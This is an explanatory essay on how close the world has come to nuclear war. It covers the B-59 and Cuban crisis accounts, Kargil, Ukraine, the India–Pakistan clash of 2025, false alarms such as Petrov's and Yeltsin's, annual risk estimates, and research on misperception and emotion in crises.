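The most famous story about 27 October concerns B-59, a Soviet submarine with one nuclear torpedo. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear weapons, gave the popular version, in which three officers voted on whether to fire it at the American ships hunting them, and only Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, voted no.

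The best available reconstruction comes from the National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington that has spent twenty years collecting the testimony. It places the incident after B-59 surfaced that night to recharge its batteries. When the captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower, he saw searchlights, low-flying aircraft and bursts of cannon fire near the boat. He thought the war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

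The evidence for even this account is weak. Savitsky never gave a public account. Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997, and avoided saying whether Savitsky had wanted to use the nuclear torpedo. He said only that a captain in that position could have dived, believing he was under attack, and that this would have meant war. The men who say Savitsky gave the order did not witness the exchange on the tower. One of them, Ryurik Ketov, was commanding a different submarine. In 2002, Burr and Blanton noted in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that other submarine commanders doubted Savitsky had given the order and thought an accident was the greater danger.

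So the vote is probably a legend, and the order to prepare the torpedo is plausible but unproven. Nobody disputes that the US Navy didn't know the submarine it was harassing carried a nuclear weapon. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed using practice depth charges to signal submarines to surface. They accepted the risk of a clash at sea without realising it could turn nuclear.

### The secret trade and Khrushchev's retreat

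On 25 October Khrushchev dictated a letter offering to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade. On the 27th he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove the Jupiters, provided that Moscow kept the promise secret. The next morning Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

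Within hours of the crisis ending, President Kennedy told his predecessors Eisenhower and Truman that he had refused to trade the missiles in Turkey, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*. Air Force leaders knew nothing of the secret agreement when the Air Force dismantled the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey in April 1963 (National Security Archive 2023). Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted only in 1989 that he had edited the trade out of Robert Kennedy's memoir. For more than twenty-five years, people who studied the crisis as a lesson in firmness therefore relied on a false account of how it ended.

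Radchenko and Zubok think the events of 27 October 1962 frightened Khrushchev into accepting a deal. The journalist Michael Dobbs argues in *One Minute to Midnight* that the real danger came from events neither leader fully controlled. McNamara came to reject the idea of crisis management, according to the CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War history.

The dates complicate this explanation. Khrushchev first offered to withdraw the missiles on 25 October, before either U-2 incident, Castro's message or the surfacing of B-59. The blockade and the American alert came before the offer, so they are more likely to have prompted it. He demanded more on the 27th, which suggests he was not panicking, and then settled within a day. The uncontrolled events probably made him hurry rather than change his mind. He also had a non-nuclear reason to retreat, since the United States had far stronger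 conventional forces around Cuba and could have taken the island.

Kennedy also gave ground. He traded away the Jupiter missiles and did not retaliate for Anderson's death. He later put the odds of nuclear war at "between one out of three and even", according to Harvard's Belfer Center. The number was a guess, but it suggests he thought the danger had been real.

### Alerts and threats after Cuba

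Later leaders often invoked nuclear weapons but seldom seem to have been close to using them. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their disputed border, Moscow raised the alert level of its missile forces in the Far East. A Soviet journalist with KGB connections then hinted in a London newspaper at a nuclear strike on China. Historians have found no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered one. Also in 1969, President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to make Moscow press North Vietnam for concessions, but neither Moscow nor Hanoi seems to have reacted.

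Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that people use the word "threat" for too many things. He distinguishes allusions to nuclear weapons, gestures meant for the rival to notice, explicit threats, and preparations for use. To judge a statement, he asks whether it came from the leader who can order a launch, whether it made a clear demand, whether the state's losses met its own criteria for nuclear use, and whether the state needed to act at once. He takes secret preparations more seriously than visible ones, because a government that intended to attack would try to hide its intention.

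Much of the disagreement about how often states have made nuclear threats comes from differing definitions of a threat. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said the United States made none between 1962 and 1984. The political scientist Richard Betts counted any official suggestion that nuclear weapons might be used, and found American threats in 1973 and 1980.

### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following winter, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts that Indian troops had left for the season. The soldiers could fire from the heights near Kargil on the road that supplied Indian forces further north. Pakistan at first claimed that the soldiers were Kashmiri militants. Pervez Musharraf, the army chief, and a few other generals had planned the operation. They hoped to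 strengthen Pakistan's position on Kashmir, and they expected India to accept the loss rather than risk a wider war.

India discovered the intruders in May 1999 and attacked uphill with infantry, artillery and then aircraft. It accepted some risk of escalation to retake the posts, but tried to keep that risk small by ordering its pilots not to cross the Line of Control, although this made the positions harder to hit. The Pakistani planners had misjudged India's willingness to fight and how other governments would react, and even China declined to support them.

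By early July India had recaptured several important peaks. Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister, flew to Washington on 4 July and agreed with President Clinton to withdraw Pakistan's forces, and the fighting ended later that month. India reported 527 soldiers killed. Pakistan's losses are still disputed, as is how much Sharif knew in advance. Sharif said the army had misled him, but Musharraf said he had briefed Sharif.

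Participants and analysts disagree about how serious the nuclear danger was. Bruce Riedel, a Clinton aide who attended the Washington meeting, wrote in 2002 that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing its nuclear forces, and that Sharif seemed not to know. Musharraf wrote in his memoirs that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational. Perkovich judges that neither country's leaders made a credible nuclear threat. If Riedel was right, Pakistan's elected leader had lost control of the most dangerous part of the crisis. Still, Sharif was losing the battle and had no foreign support, which would explain his retreat even if he did not fear nuclear war.

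### Ukraine since 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 to bring it under Moscow's control, and used nuclear threats mainly to keep other countries out of the war. Vladimir Putin warned anyone who interfered of consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". He also put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special regime of combat duty", a status that Western analysts had not heard of. President Biden wanted to help Ukraine repel the invasion while avoiding a war between NATO and Russia.

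Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich thinks only one was serious. In September 2022 Ukrainian troops routed the Russians in the Kharkiv region and were pressing them around Kherson. On 21 September Putin said that he would use all available weapons to defend Russia's territorial integrity and that he was not bluffing. Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, so by Moscow's definition the Ukrainian army was advancing into Russian territory.

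American intelligence agencies told Biden that there was up to a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine if its lines collapsed and its control of Crimea was in doubt. People often quote the figure without the condition. If the chance of such a collapse had been one in five, for example, the chance of a collapse leading to nuclear use would have been at most 10 per cent. That is still very high, and comparable to some estimates for 1962. But the collapse didn't happen, and in November 2022 the Russian army made an orderly retreat from Kherson.

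Outsiders can't check the estimate. It relied partly on intercepted Russian military communications, which remain secret, and Perkovich has heard only vague allusions to activity that might have been preparation of short-range nuclear weapons. Russian officers may also have known the Americans were listening. When the media reported Russian nuclear threats at other times, Western officials nearly always said they had seen no preparations. Their different reaction that autumn is some evidence that they were truly worried.

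American officials warned Moscow, publicly and privately, of severe consequences if it used a nuclear weapon. China's leader, Xi Jinping, also spoke out against nuclear use. On 27 October 2022 Putin said that Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether the warnings changed his mind or whether he had ever seriously considered using them.

Meanwhile, dangers arose that neither president had chosen. On 29 September 2022, a Russian fighter pilot over the Black Sea fired at a British surveillance plane carrying about thirty people, and missed. Britain publicly accepted Russia's explanation that the missile launch was a malfunction, but the BBC reported a year later that the pilot had mistaken an ambiguous order for permission to shoot. In November a missile killed two people in Poland, a NATO member. For several hours it seemed that Russia might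 have fired it, but NATO concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile.

*Escalation Management in Ukraine*, an article on the early part of the war, concludes that the Russian threats failed to stop American military aid but did limit its scope and pace. The article describes the American approach as "learning by doing", in which Washington would send a weapon it had previously withheld, wait for Moscow's reaction, and then consider the next one. Washington provided long-range rocket artillery in 2022 and agreed to send tanks in 2023, but did not let Ukraine fire American ballistic missiles into Russia until November 2024.

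Critics think that Putin was bluffing and that the delays led to the loss of Ukrainian lives and territory. They can point out that Ukraine later crossed several lines that Moscow was supposed to find intolerable, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Ukraine repeatedly attacked Crimea, seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 used drones to destroy long-range bombers at bases deep inside Russia. Russian doctrine treats attacks on the country's nuclear forces as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons.

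But these attacks came gradually, and mostly after the Russian army had recovered from its crisis of 2022, so they don't show how Putin would have reacted to all of this at once in September 2022. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* also warns that leaders can learn too much from success. After many small steps without retaliation, they may not recognise the one that crosses a limit. The delay also had causes besides nuclear fear, since American stocks were short, Ukrainian crews needed training, and Congress held up a large aid package for months.

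### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants it said Pakistan backed. Pakistan denied involvement and called for an independent investigation. India wanted to punish the groups it held responsible and discourage further attacks, while Pakistan wanted to show that India could not strike it without suffering consequences.

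| May 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 | India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it called militant bases, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft. |
| 8 | Both sides sent drones across the border. India attacked air-defence radars, including one at Lahore. |
| 9 | India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones overnight, which Pakistan denied. Shelling continued across the Line of Control. |
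| 10 | India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, including Nur Khan, near the army's headquarters. Pakistan fired missiles and drones at Indian bases. A ceasefire began that afternoon. |

To limit the risk, India first bombed militants' buildings and said it had avoided Pakistani military sites. It apparently expected Pakistan to see the strikes as a limited punishment. Pakistan treated them as an attack on its territory and shot down Indian planes. India's chief of defence staff admitted at the end of May that it had lost aircraft, though he disputed Pakistan's count. Within three days of the first strikes, India was bombing Pakistani air bases.

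Nur Khan is also close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. On 10 May the Pakistani military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the arsenal. The defence minister then said no such meeting was scheduled. The announcement could have been a nuclear signal that Pakistan quickly withdrew, or the result of confusion.

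President Trump announced the ceasefire and said, "We stopped a nuclear conflict". He claimed to have made both sides stop by threatening them with the loss of trade. Pakistan thanked him. India said that Pakistan's director of military operations had telephoned his Indian counterpart to ask for a ceasefire, and that no foreign government had mediated. The accounts partly overlap. American officials did make urgent calls to both countries, and the two officers did speak, so each side could truthfully describe the part that suited it. It remains unknown whether Pakistan would have made the call without American pressure.

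Perkovich cites studies by Indian and Pakistani analysts who concluded that neither government made a nuclear threat or thought the other had made one. Their conclusion is good evidence against Trump's claim that nuclear war was close, but weaker evidence that the fighting was safe, because the main danger may have been inadvertent escalation.

### Which risks did leaders choose, and why did they stop?

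The governments that started these crises mostly misjudged how hard the other side would resist, and weren't trying to create a shared risk of nuclear war. Khrushchev expected to hide his missiles, Musharraf expected India to accept the loss of some mountain territory, and Putin expected a short war. Deliberate brinkmanship came later in the crises, when Kennedy imposed the blockade and Putin tried to frighten off Ukraine's supporters. If that is the usual pattern, better knowledge of a rival's resolve might do more to prevent crises than to settle them once they have begun.

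Governments' own choices also contributed to these chance events. The captain of B-59 and the Soviet officers who shot down Anderson acted without orders from Moscow, but Kennedy and Khrushchev had put armed men close together in conditions that made such acts likely. Britain likewise chose to fly near the war in Ukraine. Maultsby's flight is the clearest exception, since it had nothing to do with Cuba.

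The evidence that nuclear danger made leaders hold back is strongest for Kennedy, Khrushchev and Biden. Kennedy accepted an embarrassing trade and declined to retaliate for a pilot's death. Khrushchev gave up a project on which he had staked his prestige, though he also faced a conventional defeat. Biden withheld weapons, refused to send troops, and said publicly that he wanted to avoid a third world war. Battlefield losses are enough to explain Sharif's retreat at Kargil and Russia's withdrawal from Kherson. In May 2025 India and Pakistan stopped fighting when both could claim success, and their officials have given no clear evidence that fear of nuclear war was the deciding reason.

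Surviving a crisis has not always made governments more cautious. Igor Statsenko, who commanded the Soviet missile division in Cuba, later wrote a report on how to improve such deployments. India kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control in 1999, bombed a site inside Pakistan in 2019, and attacked Pakistani air bases in 2025. Two days after that fighting ended, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India had only paused its operations and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail".

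## How close have false alarms come to causing nuclear war, and how large is the risk?

As far as outsiders know, only one false alarm has forced a national leader to consider launching nuclear missiles. That was in Russia in 1995, and he did not launch. Specialists disagree about whether good safeguards or good luck explains this record. Their estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war run from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50.

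### From sensor to launch order

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, reconstructed the American warning procedure from public sources. "Inadvertent nuclear war" is their name for a launch on a false alarm, which would take these steps:

1. A satellite detects what seem to be the hot gases of a rocket, or a radar detects an object in flight. Operators at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) hold a "missile display conference" to check it.
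2. If a different kind of sensor seems to confirm the attack, officers hold a "threat assessment conference". Bomber crews may start their engines at this point.
3. If NORAD has high confidence in the warning, it calls a "missile attack conference" and briefs the president and the defence secretary.
4. The president decides whether to launch before the incoming warheads can disrupt a coordinated reply. He might have up to half an hour if the missiles come from another continent, and almost no time if a submarine fires them from near the coast.
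5. If he gives the order, crews check that it is genuine and fire. They cannot call a ballistic missile back.

Most false alarms end at the first step, because something that causes a false warning from a satellite rarely causes one from a radar too. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD held 999 missile display conferences but only six threat assessment conferences. No missile attack conference is publicly known to have taken place. NORAD stopped releasing the figures in the mid-1980s.

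The procedure is less safe in a crisis. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, reported that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis, intelligence would already suggest war, so one faulty sensor might be enough to justify that confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat a sensor failure as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

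### Where five alarms stopped

On 9 November 1979 an operator mistakenly fed a simulated attack into NORAD's live system, and screens showed a massive Soviet strike. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip worth 46 cents made screens show 2 incoming missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. Each alarm ended within minutes at a threat assessment conference, because the satellites and radars themselves had detected no missiles.

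But one of these alarms may have nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, wrote that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a report of 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when the aide called back to say it was a false alarm.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more, and the ground radars showed nothing. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits him with breaking protocol by not informing his superiors, but in his own later accounts he telephoned them and said the system had malfunctioned. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust. Barrett and colleagues treat the alarm as roughly equivalent to a threat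 assessment conference that went no further. Petrov was not the last obstacle to a launch, because his superiors would also have had to believe the warning.

The false alarm of 25 January 1995 reached President Boris Yeltsin. Scientists in Norway had launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who saw what looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin was ever close to ordering a launch, and relations with Washington were good at the time.

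India's accident of 9 March 2022 was worse in one respect, because the missile was real. An Indian crew accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed. After the launch, the outcome depended on Pakistan, which did not fire back. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later. If the same missile had crossed the border during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistani commanders would have had good reason to think it was an attack.

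### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters staff practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. Many historians believe that Soviet leaders feared it was cover for a real attack. Soviet intelligence had been running Project RYaN since 1981 to detect preparations for a Western surprise attack. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Jones (2008), in *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation*, describes the 1983 war scare as a dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation.

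In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) disputes this. He found that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly.

Both could be partly right, since an air force can put some squadrons on alert as a precaution without the country's leaders expecting war. Miles's findings are strong evidence against the claim that Moscow was close to a preemptive attack. They are weaker evidence against the danger that NATO would have responded to the Soviet alert by raising its own, which would have shown Soviet officers real preparations on top of simulated ones. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general, learned of the Soviet alert and chose not to respond. A 1990 review by the president's intelligence advisers judged his choice fortunate but ill-informed, since he hadn't known how frightened the Soviets might be.

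### Can careful organisations prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly leads to the next. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces and found many more near-accidents than he had expected.

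Sagan also argued that adding safeguards can cause accidents, because it makes a system more complex. Both American alarms support his argument. The simulated attack of 1979 was meant to test the warning system, and the chip that failed in 1980 corrupted messages that NORAD sent constantly to check that its lines were working. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer had to drive onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

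Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other Berkeley researchers were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They credited backup systems, constant training, learning from small mistakes, and letting whoever sees a danger act on it. The warning system has some of these strengths. Officers stopped all six serious alarms between 1977 and 1983, and NORAD moved its testing off the live system after 1979 and improved its error checks after 1980.

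The absence of an accidental nuclear war fits both theories, since Sagan did not predict one in any particular decade. But errors have kept happening, which fits his theory better. The 1980 alarm came only seven months after the one in 1979. Barrett and colleagues note that in 2007 an American crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country by mistake, and that in 2010 controllers lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for 45 minutes. Carrier crews land aircraft every day and learn from their mistakes, whereas nobody in a warning centre has ever handled a real nuclear attack, so nobody knows how well the training for one works.

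### Was it luck?

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in our control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. He counts an escape from nuclear war as lucky if it happened for reasons unrelated to the controls, or because the controls failed. For example, Kennedy did not know where the Soviets kept their warheads in Cuba, which probably helped dissuade him from bombing. Chatham House, a London research institute, also concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. Weiner (2023) criticises accounts of such incidents that imply deterrence "fails safe", as though cooler heads were bound to prevail.

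Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that the people in charge had nearly always been careful, and that most of the supposed close calls were not very close. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, also thinks the alarm is overdone, and says there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

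Much of this dispute is about whether to classify human judgement as part of the system or as luck. Tertrais can count Petrov's scepticism as the system working, since armies put officers in warning centres to use their judgement. Pelopidas can count it as luck if a different officer might have passed the warning on. Petrov himself favoured the second reading, saying that his colleagues were all professional soldiers trained to obey orders, whereas he had a civilian education.

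Luck probably mattered more in the timing of the alarms than in how officers handled them. None of the five alarms above came during a direct confrontation on the scale of October 1962. This would be unsurprising if alarms and crises were independent. Barrett and colleagues estimate that the most likely rate is one Cuba-like crisis every fifty years, lasting 13 to 30 days. At that rate, a serious American alarm would coincide with such a crisis by chance about once in a thousand years. But crises also produce alarms, as in the Duluth incident during the Cuban missile crisis, because forces are on alert, people are nervous and routines change.

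### How analysts estimate the annual risk

If the risk of nuclear war were 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for fifty years would be 0.995^50, or about 78 per cent. The risk over fifty years would therefore be about 22 per cent.

The risk of nuclear war can vary from year to year. Together, 49 years at 0.1 per cent and one year at 20 per cent give a total risk of about 24 per cent. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, thinks the risk has been uneven. He estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 per cent of all the risk in the 66 years after 1955. If so, avoiding one such crisis would reduce the risk more than many years of small improvements in peacetime.

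One way to estimate the risk is to count near misses. Tertrais's 12 technical incidents come to about one every six years. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a war, the annual risk from such incidents would be about 1 in 600. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would be 1 in 60,000. The estimate therefore depends on the chance that an incident leads to war, which is harder to determine than the number of incidents. The political scientist Andrew Bennett adds that secrecy makes every list of close calls incomplete and biased, so a list can at best help to set a lower bound on the risk.

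Another method breaks the path to war into stages and multiplies their probabilities. In a preliminary 2008 analysis, Hellman considered only wars that grow out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. He assumed that such a crisis occurs about once in fifty years, that it has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that such use has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02 per cent a year, and the high figures give 0.5 per cent. For all causes together, he suggested roughly 1 per cent a year. Only the assumed frequency of crises has any historical basis, and it is based on a single crisis.

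In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the danger of nuclear war after Russia invaded Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once a year, up from once every fifteen years before the invasion. With a six-shot revolver, that would be an annual risk of 17 per cent. The world would still have had a 58 per cent chance of surviving three years at that risk, so its survival is only weak evidence against his estimate.

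Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed model of how false alarms could lead to American or Russian launches. They combined the NORAD figures with estimates of how often crises occur, how long leaders have to decide and whether they would fire, and ran the model 10,000 times with different values. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.9 per cent a year and their mean 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. About half of the risk came from calm periods. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 per cent.

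The weakest part of the model is its estimate of whether a leader would launch in response to a false alarm. For events that have never happened, the model uses a standard formula that starts by treating every probability as equally likely. After n safe outcomes, the average estimate of the probability of failure is 1/(n + 2). Only one alarm is known to have reached a leader, in 1995, so the formula gives a one in three chance that the next leader to face one would launch. That number comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. The model also assumes that Soviet and Russian systems produce false alarms at American rates, and that rates from 1977 to 1983 still hold. The model's ranges are presented as more reliable than any single figure.

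The remaining way to estimate the risk is to ask people. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the largest survey of nuclear experts so far, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

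The survey also covered a launch by a state that wrongly believed it was under attack. The median expert gave this a 1.3 per cent chance of happening before 2030, and the superforecasters gave it 0.1 per cent. The experts' figure works out to about 0.2 per cent a year, roughly a quarter of the Barrett model's median.

| Source | Event | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war arising from a Cuba-like crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
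| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% (median) |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | About 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | About 0.05% |
| Survey of 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Any use in combat | 0.68% |
| Survey of 79 security experts, 2005 | Any nuclear attack, including by terrorists | 2.2% |

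The estimates in the table differ partly because they cover different events. Even on the same question, the experts' median estimate is five times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters proved their skill mostly on questions one to six months ahead, and nobody knows whether that skill extends to forecasts twenty years ahead. The experts may know more about the subject, but they may also have chosen to study it because it worried them. Both groups answered in spring 2024, before the India–Pakistan fighting of 2025 and the end of New START.

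Short-term forecasts are easier to check, but a single outcome rarely shows which forecast was right. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists several from autumn 2022. In early October, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16 per cent chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. In mid-November, after the Russian retreat from Kherson, Good Judgment gave 5 per cent. Russia did not detonate one, which was the likelier outcome under both forecasts.

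Newer surveys report more alarming figures but do not estimate the probability of nuclear war. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), 40 per cent of the strategists and foresight specialists who responded expected another world war within ten years. This does not imply a 40 per cent probability of war, and a world war need not be nuclear.

### What eighty-one quiet years can rule out

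Statisticians can use the number of years without nuclear war to set an upper limit on the annual risk. If they reject any risk that would have given less than a 5 per cent chance of no nuclear war in n years, the limit u satisfies (1 − u)^n = 0.05. Barrett and colleagues counted 37 years and got a limit of about 8 per cent. For the 81 years since 1945, the limit is about 3.6 per cent, which is higher than every estimate in the table.

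Smaller risks are harder to tell apart. Someone who initially thought a 0.1 per cent and a 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war equally likely should, after 81 years without one, favour the lower figure by only about two to one.

The absence of great wars since 1945 doesn't settle the matter either. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated histories in which the risk of war stayed constant from 1823 to 2003, and most contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the decades after 1940. Nuclear deterrence may still have made large wars less likely, but such wars are so rare that the effect would be hard to detect.

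The historical record may also be biased, because only survivors can examine it. If a thousand Earths had each faced a 2 per cent annual risk, from 1945, of a war that killed everyone, about 195 would still have inhabitants today. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, about 922 would. People on every surviving Earth would look back on a history without such a war. Some philosophers conclude that this record is no evidence of how large the risk was, because nobody could have lived to observe a different one. Others reply that we were more likely to be alive today if the risk was low, so our survival still counts as evidence.

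This problem is less serious for the wars in the 2024 survey. A war that killed 10 million people would leave billions alive to record it, so the absence of such a war is evidence, though weak, that the risk is low. The bias is strongest for a war that would leave almost no survivors.

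## How do misperception and emotion change decisions in a crisis?

Powell raised an objection to brinkmanship in 1985. Suppose each leader firmly controls his forces, so nuclear war can begin only if one of them orders it. Launching would bring devastating retaliation, so a rational leader never launches, and his rival knows this. The probability of war is then zero, even in a crisis that looks alarming, so neither side has a reason to give way. Powell wrote that Schelling's threat "relies on a particular irrational act". In his later models, Powell simply assumed that a crisis carries some risk of disaster.

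An accident, such as a collision between two warships or the explosion of one warhead, leads to nuclear war only if a leader responds by starting one. The risk of war from an incident is therefore the chance that the incident happens multiplied by the chance that a leader responds that way. If the first is 10 per cent and the second is 5 per cent, the risk is 0.5 per cent. If leaders are perfectly rational and well informed, the second is zero, and so is the risk, however likely the incident is.

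### Chance that comes from people

Pauly and McDermott, political scientists at Brown University, replied to Powell in 2023 that the second number is above zero because leaders are human and can do things they would have rejected a week earlier, even while they keep full authority over their weapons. A rival can't be sure that they won't, and that doubt is enough to make a nuclear threat frightening. Pauly and McDermott add ledges to Schelling's cliff. A climber who slips will probably land on one and must then decide whether to climb back up or go further down.

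They describe three ways chance enters a crisis. The first is through accidents. Leaders can make accidents more likely, for instance by letting pilots fly dangerously close to enemy aircraft, but someone still has to choose how to respond when one happens.

The second is a loss of self-control, in which panic, anger or humiliation drives the leader's choice. Pauly and McDermott also include false alarms and misread intentions in this category. That seems a poor fit, since a calm president could also act on a false radar report.

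Third, leaders can lose control over others. In September 1944 the head of the Royal Air Force told Arthur Harris, who commanded its bombers, to concentrate on oil and transport targets. Harris preferred to bomb cities, and in October only 6 per cent of his bomb tonnage went to oil targets. A nuclear commander with that temperament could start a war his government didn't want.

During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy wrote to NATO's commander about possible "selective nuclear attacks" to show a willingness to use nuclear weapons. He acknowledged that the allies would only partly control what followed, and that the Soviets might respond with an all-out preemptive attack.

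Schelling recognized some of this. He wrote of an adversary that "we may surprise him for the same reason that we may surprise ourselves", but he did not investigate what would make a leader surprise himself. Pauly and McDermott use psychology to investigate that question.

Their critics mostly accept that emotion matters but question what follows from it. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a roundtable on the article, includes three responses. Joshua Rovner doubts that these mechanisms help anyone coerce a rival. Leaders tend to overrate their enemies' competence, so they are slow to believe that an enemy is losing control. People who have been attacked would often rather take revenge than make concessions. Rovner also points to eight decades without nuclear war and suggests that brinkmanship threats may be neither useful nor very dangerous.

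Rovner's argument is stronger on whether nuclear coercion is useful than on how dangerous it is. Successful cases of nuclear coercion are hard to find, although the American alert of October 1962 seems to have softened Khrushchev's position. But as the earlier estimates showed, the absence of nuclear war is compatible with a moderate annual risk. Pauly and McDermott replied that the net effect of psychology on coercion is still unclear.

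Marika Landau-Wells adds that a threat depends on what its target believes. If a leader is close to losing his temper but his rival thinks he is calm, his temper doesn't affect the bargaining, though it greatly increases the danger.

Janice Gross Stein asks for more precision about which emotions lead to which actions. If the Russian army suddenly faced defeat in Ukraine, she notes, panic might push Moscow towards a settlement or the use of a nuclear weapon. A theory that allows for both can explain either outcome afterwards, but a government can't use it to predict which one to expect.

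### Misreading the other side

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders' mistakes about their rivals tend to lean in one direction. Rational leaders can also misjudge a rival because they are uncertain, but uncertainty alone should make them too trusting about as often as too suspicious.

Misperception can create a spiral of hostility. Suppose a government puts its bombers on alert because it fears an attack, and its rival responds by sending submarines to sea. The first government never meant to attack and assumes its rival knows this, so it concludes that the submarines can't be a defensive measure and takes a further step. Each side then has good evidence that the other is preparing for war, but doesn't see that it helped produce that evidence.

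Jervis did not think every conflict is a spiral. Some rivals are aggressive, and a government that treats them as frightened will encourage them. A threat may stop an aggressor, but it will make a frightened state more afraid, and in a crisis the two can look much the same.

Leaders also tend to see a rival as more unified than it is. During the Cold War, many American officials treated the Soviet government as a single disciplined body. They knew that their own government was divided, and assumed that Moscow understood this. A leader with this bias will think an unauthorised act was ordered from the top. When Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without asking Moscow, it was natural for officials in Washington to infer that Khrushchev had decided to escalate.

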